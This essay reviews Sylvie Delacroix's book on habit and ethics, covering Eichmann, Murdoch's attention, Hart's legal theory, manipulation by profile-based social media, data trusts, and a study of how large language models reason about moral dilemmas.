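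At his trial, Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations, quoted Kant's categorical imperative fairly accurately and pointed out that he had refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential sponsors. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, thought he took this refusal as proof that he had done his duty against his own inclinations. Delacroix borrows Arendt's phrase about safeguards "against the words and the presence of others" and applies it to principled reflection. Pauer-Studer and Velleman quote the phrase in context, where Arendt is describing Eichmann's inability to think from anyone else's standpoint. He had complained at length to the Jewish policeman interrogating him that he had never reached a higher rank in the SS. Arendt's diagnosis was that Eichmann did not think, even though he could recite a principle, so it is awkward support for Delacroix's worry about too much reasoning.

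Pauer-Studer and Velleman also explain the crimes differently, arguing that people under the Nazis could keep their abstract moral principles but misread the situations to which they applied them. Their conclusion that reasoning from first principles is not enough to correct such misreadings supports Delacroix. But they blame the misreadings partly on "socially inculcated habits of moral perception", and they do not suggest that people should simply have trusted their feelings.

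The history they recount gives another reason for caution. By the summer of 1941, men in the firing squads were breaking down from shooting people one at a time. One SS commander later claimed that an execution in Minsk had shaken even Himmler, who then asked a subordinate to consider other ways of killing. If so, revulsion led Himmler to look for a method that would be easier on the killers.

Delacroix concedes that so few diaries can hardly support a general conclusion. They also come only from people who went ahead, so they cannot show how often disgust made someone refuse. Kretschmer also wanted habit to finish what his principle had begun, so his case is good evidence that both reasoning and habit can suppress a moral reaction, and it supports the two equally.

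### Attention and the Other

Delacroix takes her alternative from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that the way a person has been seeing people and situations mostly settles a choice before the person faces it. Murdoch called this continuous background effort the work of attention.

Deliberate concentration is a poor substitute for attention. Delacroix can repeat the new school pick-up point to herself as she cycles, but she may then fail to notice a neighbour calling for help. People also cannot concentrate on correcting a habit they do not know they have, such as discounting what a neighbour says because she is mentally ill. Delacroix therefore describes attention as "a way of having a habit" and denies that it is an extra habit for monitoring the others. She accepts that attention can also fail.

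Attention does not require empathy. In the virtual consultation with Chris and his son, a doctor who felt strongly for the loud father might have overlooked the boy. Delacroix suggests in a footnote that autistic adults who work out moral rules by explicit reasoning might have done better. This is speculation, but it is odd coming from her, because it means that rules can sometimes direct attention to someone empathy would miss.

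Attention to people requires what Delacroix calls responsiveness to the Other, the ability to let an encounter unsettle one's learned way of dealing with people. "The Other" stands for everyone a person has not learned to see as having a claim on them. Nobody can respond to everyone all the time, and she asks only that people be ready to suspend their usual pattern. She says deliberation only occasionally prompts them to do so.

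Delacroix draws on the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi to explain how people can go from noticing someone to criticising a practice. An internal critic holds a community to values it already professes, and an external critic applies a standard from elsewhere. In what Jaeggi calls "immanent criticism", the critic looks for norms built into a practice, even if nobody has put them into words. In end-of-life care, a critic might argue that medicine has always depended on serving the patient, and that prolonging life regardless of the consequences no longer does so. Jaeggi stresses that this kind of criticism requires theory. A person with a "good eye" may see that people are suffering, but needs a theory to recognise the suffering as exploitation. Delacroix is mainly concerned with how people keep the ability to see the suffering.

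Her most uncomfortable example is Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed and maimed people with mail bombs because he believed technology was destroying society. His lawyers wanted to save him from the death penalty by presenting him as mentally ill. He objected fiercely but reluctantly spoke to a psychiatrist, and his lawyers used the results against his wishes. He told the judge that he "would rather die" than have this defence imposed on him. When the judge refused to let him represent himself, he pleaded guilty to avoid that defence. He later wrote that his lawyers meant well but were conventional people, blind to some of what the case involved.

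Delacroix allows that Kaczynski's lawyers may have agonised over the decision, and she does not accuse them of inattention. She is interested in how readily a society defers to psychiatrists, and how a diagnosis can lead others to hear a person's voice as that of a mentally ill person. Few people diagnosed by psychiatrists could protest as eloquently as Kaczynski. Yet his eloquence makes the case an imperfect illustration of her view, since a reader who comes to doubt the lawyers' decision is probably persuaded at least partly by his arguments.

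### Rare but decisive

*Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?*, published in a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Jurisprudence*, defends the importance of reason. The commentator agrees that philosophers have neglected habit and that people seldom deliberate, but argues that deliberation can matter even if it is rare, because it may decide the moments on which a person's moral growth depends.

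The commentator imagines Jim, who grew up among racists but has since become convinced that racism is wrong. He comes across a wounded woman from another ethnic group. His old habits fill him with repugnance, and he wants to run away. He makes a rational effort to overcome the urge and helps her. It is hard to describe this as pre-reflective intelligence at work, because Jim has to overcome his pre-reflective reaction to help her.

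Comparing Jim with Kretschmer raises a serious difficulty for Delacroix. Both men have a strong gut reaction, regard it as a leftover they should get rid of, and use a conviction to override it. Yet Jim is right and Kretschmer is monstrously wrong. The commentator asks how anyone can tell which habits to keep despite social pressure and which to give up, and suggests that only a rational analysis of the situation can do it. Plasticity cannot distinguish the two cases, since both men are trying to change.

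The commentator also says that Delacroix traces the perpetrators' disgust to the habits of their earlier lives. In chapter four, though, she calls such reactions "spontaneous moral sentiments" and does not say where they come from. The commentator's version would fit her theory better in one respect, because if naturalists have only socially conditioned emotions to work with, the disgust presumably had a history too. But then it came from the same kind of source as Jim's repugnance, and its spontaneity is no reason to trust it.

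Chapter five offers material for an answer. Jim's effort brings him closer to the woman in front of him, while Kretschmer's is meant to stop the dead from affecting him. Delacroix could distinguish the two men by their responsiveness to the Other, without first deciding which of them has the better theory. She could also ask how Jim became an anti-racist, since the commentator begins the story after Jim's conversion. He may have read a persuasive argument or met someone who did not fit what he had learned.

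This answer works because Jim's case involves only one person who needs help. When a doctor must choose between a father and a child, or relatives disagree about a feeding tube, being responsive does not settle whose claim should prevail. Being responsive also assumes that other people matter, and the commentator asks what kind of thing such a value is. The commentator suspects that Delacroix favours a pragmatist view, on which values exist only in concrete situations and conduct. That view would fit the carpenter's workshop, but she never works it out in detail.

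Delacroix gives reasoning a larger role than her emphasis on habit suggests. Near the end of chapter five, she calls for small forums, like those that already exist in medicine, where people can put half-formed intuitions into words and turn them into arguments fit for public debate. Someone in these forums will have to judge which intuitions are worth keeping, and will need reasons to do so.

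## Law and data-driven systems as makers of habit

The forums Delacroix wants depend on people who are still willing to judge things for themselves. In the second part of the book, she argues that legal institutions and personalisation algorithms can both weaken this willingness. Much of their value comes from sparing people decisions, but they can also leave people with habits they no longer question.

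### Hart and the sheep

In *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart sharply distinguished habits from rules. John Austin had explained law through commands and a habit of obedience. Hart replied that people can all do the same thing without having a rule about it. A rule exists, he argued, only when at least some of them treat the behaviour as a standard for everyone and criticise those who depart from it. He called this attitude the internal point of view.

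Hart imagined a small community before law. It has rules against violence, theft and deception, which last only if most members accept them. But nobody has the authority to say exactly what the rules are, change them, or decide whether someone has broken one. A legal system adds officials and rules about rules, above all a "rule of recognition" that identifies what counts as law. The society can then adapt much faster. The drawback is that only the officials need to accept the law as a standard, while everyone else may simply obey. Hart thought such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse.

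Delacroix shares the worry but thinks Hart could not explain it, because he had left habit out of his account of how law arises. Later theorists were blunter about habit. Scott Shapiro, for example, writes that "habits are not normative activities". Hart was less hostile to it. In 1952 he reviewed a book that treated intelligent behaviour as a refinement of habit and recommended its analysis to other philosophers. Delacroix suspects that he kept habit simple in *The Concept of Law* partly to make the contrast with rules easier to teach.

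Hart also set a low bar for acceptance. An official may accept the law out of an unreflecting, inherited attitude or a mere wish to do as others do. Delacroix agrees with the legal theorist Michael Wilkinson that acceptance of this kind offers no protection, however many people share it, because a whole population could accept its laws this way and still be sheeplike.

### From a family name to a public register

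Delacroix uses the example of names to trace a path from repeated behaviour to law and back. Neighbours call everyone in a family by one name, and out of habit they keep doing so when some members move away. Then the family quarrels, or has children by several partners, and the neighbours consider what the name is for. They can now adapt the habit to a purpose, and may decide that the name should follow the mother's line. In time the community gathers to mark each naming, condemns parents who fail to name a child, and sets up a public register, and the law does not recognise a child who is not registered.

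She offers this path as an alternative to theories that model law on shared plans or conventions. Friends who agree to a weekly park run know when they started and what they want from it. Most people are part of legal practices they never agreed to start, whose aims keep shifting and whose unwritten norms nobody finishes learning. The contrast is persuasive against the view that law is deliberate from beginning to end. But the naming story is invented, and Delacroix does not trace any actual law along the whole path.

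Law in turn changes habits. Delacroix thinks the legalisation of gay marriage is prompting people to rethink marriage, family and parenthood more widely. Other laws allow what she calls "normative holidays". Once the state provides social security, people who would have worked out with their neighbours how to help the poorest may stop thinking about it. Officials can stop thinking too. She imagines senior civil servants so bored that they amend social security rules by reacting to cues, with no interest in what they are for.

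The philosopher Joseph Raz explains why people might welcome letting the law decide for them. He argues that law has legitimate authority over someone who does better by following it than by weighing all the reasons personally. Following the law saves effort, but it is safe only if people keep checking that the law still serves them, and Delacroix fears that fewer and fewer will do so. They may forget that people made the law and can remake it, or find public questions too complicated to hold a view on. She calls both conditions forms of alienation and compares the unused capacity for judgement to a muscle that has gone limp. She expects both to be worse where institutions are rigid and top-down.

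Chapter six gives no evidence that people judge less for themselves where the state does more for them. The effect could also be the opposite, since someone who no longer has to organise food for a neighbour has more time to campaign about poverty. Following a rule without thinking does not always dull judgement either. The political theorist Stephen Holmes points out that hospital emergency staff rehearse protocols because they know how stress affects their thinking, and that the protocols leave them freer to improvise. Delacroix could accept this, since she values habits that free attention for other things. The danger would then be losing the ability to revise a protocol afterwards.

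In 2017 Sean Coyle, whom Delacroix thanks in her acknowledgements, reviewed her article "Law and Habits", an earlier version of the argument, for the online journal Jotwell. He found its analysis of the two-way relationship between law and habit enlightening, though he mostly summarised it. By his account, Delacroix argued that Hart was right about the sheep but unhelpful or wrong to say that a legal system can rest on official acceptance alone. In the book, she treats it as a fact that established legal systems can do this. The later position makes the danger greater, because a system that needs only its officials' acceptance will not collapse when everyone else stops paying attention.

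### The burglar alarm

Chapter seven is about profile-based optimisation, which means tailoring what a person sees or is offered to traits inferred from data. Delacroix imagines a social media user whose contact has been burgled. The platform shows her more crime reports and right-wing political content, suggests new contacts who worry about safety, and times burglar alarm adverts for when she seems anxious. She buys an alarm. Three months later a watchdog finds that the adverts were manipulative, and she can get a refund. But she doesn't regret buying the alarm, and by then she has joined the neighbourhood watch, is campaigning for random identity checks in the streets, and ignores invitations from old friends.

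Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly exploiting someone's traits or vulnerabilities to steer her decisions. The adverts fit this definition, but Delacroix thinks something would still be wrong after the refund had dealt with them. She does not want to widen the definition to cover every influence that bypasses deliberation. People influence one another in this way all the time, mostly harmlessly, and those who do it well are usually said to have emotional intelligence.

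The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she acquired it. This test works when the influence was limited, because she can check the trait against the rest of her outlook. In the burglar alarm case, the same feed has shaped her politics and her friendships, so little of her outlook is independent of the feed.

Delacroix herself diagnoses the problem as alienation, in a sense she takes from Rahel Jaeggi, whose account of criticism she used in chapter five. Jaeggi thinks people become alienated when they can no longer treat their relationships and roles as open to experiment, though she does not object to settled relationships as such. When men fix women in feminine roles, for instance, they turn what a woman does into what she is. Delacroix thinks profiling does something similar, because companies treat a user's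 past clicks as a guide to who she is and choose what she encounters next on that basis.

Alienation in this sense can occur without deception, so greater transparency would not cure it. A user could read a full explanation of her feed and still be unable to rebuild it. She could also be content, which makes her alienation hard to detect. Someone who had thought carefully about crime and changed her mind might also join the neighbourhood watch and drift away from old friends. The supposed difference is that she could still change her mind again, but Delacroix does not say how anyone could tell.

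### From a profile to a fixed habit

Delacroix's warning is a chain of claims, and the later ones have less evidence behind them. The first is about inference. Everyone profiles, but companies do it with far more data. One bad encounter may teach someone to avoid large dogs, while a company may find that people who use a certain kind of gym tend to buy barbecues at the first sign of sunshine, which advertisers will pay to know. She cites a 2013 paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues, which reports that private traits can be predicted from people's digital records.

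Platforms then use the inferred traits to choose content that keeps each user engaged for longer. Delacroix has some evidence for this too. Facebook researchers altered what users saw, without their consent, to test whether emotions spread through a network. Other researchers ran controlled advertising campaigns and found that Facebook's explanations of why people saw particular adverts could be misleading.

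It is less certain that users end up meeting fewer unfamiliar views, and chapter seven does not settle this factual question. Delacroix relies on the well-known tendency of people to seek out others like themselves, which recommendation algorithms can reinforce, but she concedes in a footnote that empirical studies of social media and polarisation give "a more nuanced picture". Companies also have a reason to surprise people. In an earlier paper, *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018), she mentions research on adding "serendipitous" suggestions to recommender systems to keep users interested. She also acknowledges that Black Lives Matter activists used social media to show many people footage of police brutality they would not otherwise have seen.

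Delacroix draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt to explain why a narrower range would matter. He thought that people develop their powers fully only if they encounter a variety of situations. She admits that this is hard to verify, and says that psychological research on monotony comes closest. She also accepts that every habitat narrows what its inhabitants see. But people who move into a village change it in ways that nobody planned, while it changes them, and she objects that users have no comparable part in shaping a platform.

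Delacroix then argues that users lose room to experiment. Someone cannot casually try out an opinion, because the platform adds what she reads to her profile and adjusts what she sees. This seems overstated. A profile that responds to a few clicks is not very rigid, and it might move her into a new set of views rather quickly. The problem may be that she gets much more of the new opinion before she has decided what she thinks of it.

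In the last step of the chain, habits harden because nothing disturbs them. Delacroix bases this step on Jaeggi's theory and cites no study that follows users over time to see whether their habits become harder to change. Her reviewers have not challenged her on this. *Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?* calls law and social media interesting examples of how habits become rigid, then moves on to the role of reason.

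### What change costs a person

Computer systems can also be slow to adapt. Programmers often store the results of frequent calculations to save time, and these results may mislead when circumstances change. In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix describes a related problem with Bayesian learning, in which a system revises its estimates as data arrive. The more data it has, the less each new item counts. For example, a system that has simply averaged 999 observations moves its estimate only a thousandth of the way towards the next one, however surprising it is. Researchers have designed methods that always keep a little uncertainty in the model, so that it can still respond to change.

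An engineer who clears out such a pattern loses only some efficiency, whereas a person has to act against the bodily sensations Damasio described, which can be painful. Delacroix quotes Proust, who compared the effect of certain novels to "temporary bereavements". The difference makes the relationship between platform and user more unequal, though she does not draw this conclusion. A company can reorder a feed overnight, but the woman with the burglar alarm would have to give up friends and convictions. The difference also means that companies could loosen these systems with little loss of efficiency if they wanted to.

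In the 2018 paper, Delacroix also doubted that autonomous machines that make moral decisions were desirable. She argued that people often change morally because something surprises and unsettles them, whereas machines would change by calculation. She expected the two to diverge morally until they could no longer understand each other. Her argument depends on the claim that computers cannot be unsettled as people are, and she acknowledged that any answer about future computers would be speculation. Independently of that claim, she proposed that designers of decision-support systems make them regularly jolt their users out of "moral torpor".

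### Aisha's science lessons

Delacroix develops that proposal further as ensemble contestability, a set of design features that let users compare differently trained versions of a system and continuously feed criticism back into it. Her case study is an imagined remote school that chooses lessons to fit each pupil's profile. One pupil, Aisha, asks why her science lessons are so much easier than her twin brother Paul's, and Delacroix works through four ways the school could respond.

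In one version, the course coordinator sends Aisha a link to a simplified model of the algorithm, but she can't use it. In another, he tells her she would probably have had harder lessons if her psychological test results had been different. Delacroix thinks this second explanation could do harm, because a girl who is told she copes badly with challenges may start to believe it.

A better coordinator shows Aisha what other systems would recommend. One system ignores the psychological tests. Another comes in two versions, one trained on data from girls' schools and the other on data from boys' schools. The recommendations differ so much that Aisha begins to doubt the easy lessons, and she can ask to try the girls' school version.

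Delacroix's preferred school goes further and regularly moves all its pupils from one system to another. It tells them when they switch and asks them to rate and describe how challenged and motivated they felt. Parents and coordinators give separate feedback, and everyone can join a wider debate about what education is for. She thinks the debate is essential because without it pupils might compare systems as they compare sweets, or lose interest.

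The name comes from ensemble methods in machine learning, in which engineers train several models and combine their answers, for instance by a vote. Delacroix would leave out the vote and let users see the disagreement. But the school would still choose which systems to compare, and it could pick several that share a questionable assumption. Pupils might also score comfortable lessons higher than lessons that teach them more. Above all, the scheme needs a provider that wants roughly what its users want. Delacroix concedes that social media companies do not, so the remedy would not help the woman with the burglar alarm.

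### Pooling data rights

For social media, Delacroix turns to the data that social media companies depend on. In 2019, she and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed the bottom-up data trust, in which members pool their data or their legal rights over it. A professional trustee, who owes the members undivided loyalty, negotiates terms with companies and monitors any agreement to share the data. People could choose between trusts with different aims, and switch when their own aims changed.

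European law already gives individuals a right to see the data that organisations hold about them, but few can make much use of it alone. Delacroix cites a 2018 study by René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten, who examined replies to such requests. Organisations mostly ignored specific questions the first time, but were more likely to give an individual answer to a follow-up. Some large organisations said they had never received a request, although the right was nearly twenty years old. These findings are good evidence that individuals struggle, and the researchers also argued that people would have more power if they acted together, an idea that a data trust would test.

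AcademicJobs' *sylvie delacroix*, a profile of her career, dates the first data trust pilots to 2022. They came about through the Data Trusts Initiative, which she co-chairs and which the McGovern Foundation funds, according to GESDA's *Sylvie Delacroix*. A pilot can show that people are able to run a trust. Delacroix also hopes that trusts will replace the habit of clicking away consent notices with habits of taking part, but showing that would require studying the members.

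A data trust could fail in several ways. One with few members would have little bargaining power. The European right to move data from one company to another covers only what a person has "provided", actively or passively, so a company might keep the profile it has inferred. Members could also leave everything to the trustee and so take another normative holiday, though Delacroix allows for trusts with wide delegation as well as trusts run like cooperatives.

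### Asking a chatbot

The book is mainly about feeds and recommendations, but people can now put moral questions directly to a chatbot. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight models handled moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his wife. The models' ethical reasoning was "broadly convergent". They added disclaimers and stressed that reasonable people disagree, but rarely avoided a choice when the prompt required one.

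If the finding holds more widely, someone who consults a second chatbot for a different view may get much the same reasoning. That would narrow people's views even without a personal profile. The models' answers also invited further discussion, though, which might keep a question open. The study did not measure how the answers affected users. To learn whether chatbots narrow moral views, researchers would need to follow chatbot users over months and compare the considerations they raise with those non-users raise.

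Delacroix's later work moves in this direction. Her paper *Lost in Conversation?* (2024) concerns interpretation, uncertainty and large language models. AcademicJobs lists current projects on how these models can communicate uncertainty in morally loaded situations in ways that strengthen people's agency, and on AI in professional judgement, particularly in healthcare and justice. This extends the book's argument, because a single answer could provide the friction that Aisha gets from comparing several systems. A doctor who asked about Chris's heart valve might think again about Tom if the answer made clear how little information it could offer about the family. But the eight models already hedged routinely, and users may get into the habit of skipping the hedging.
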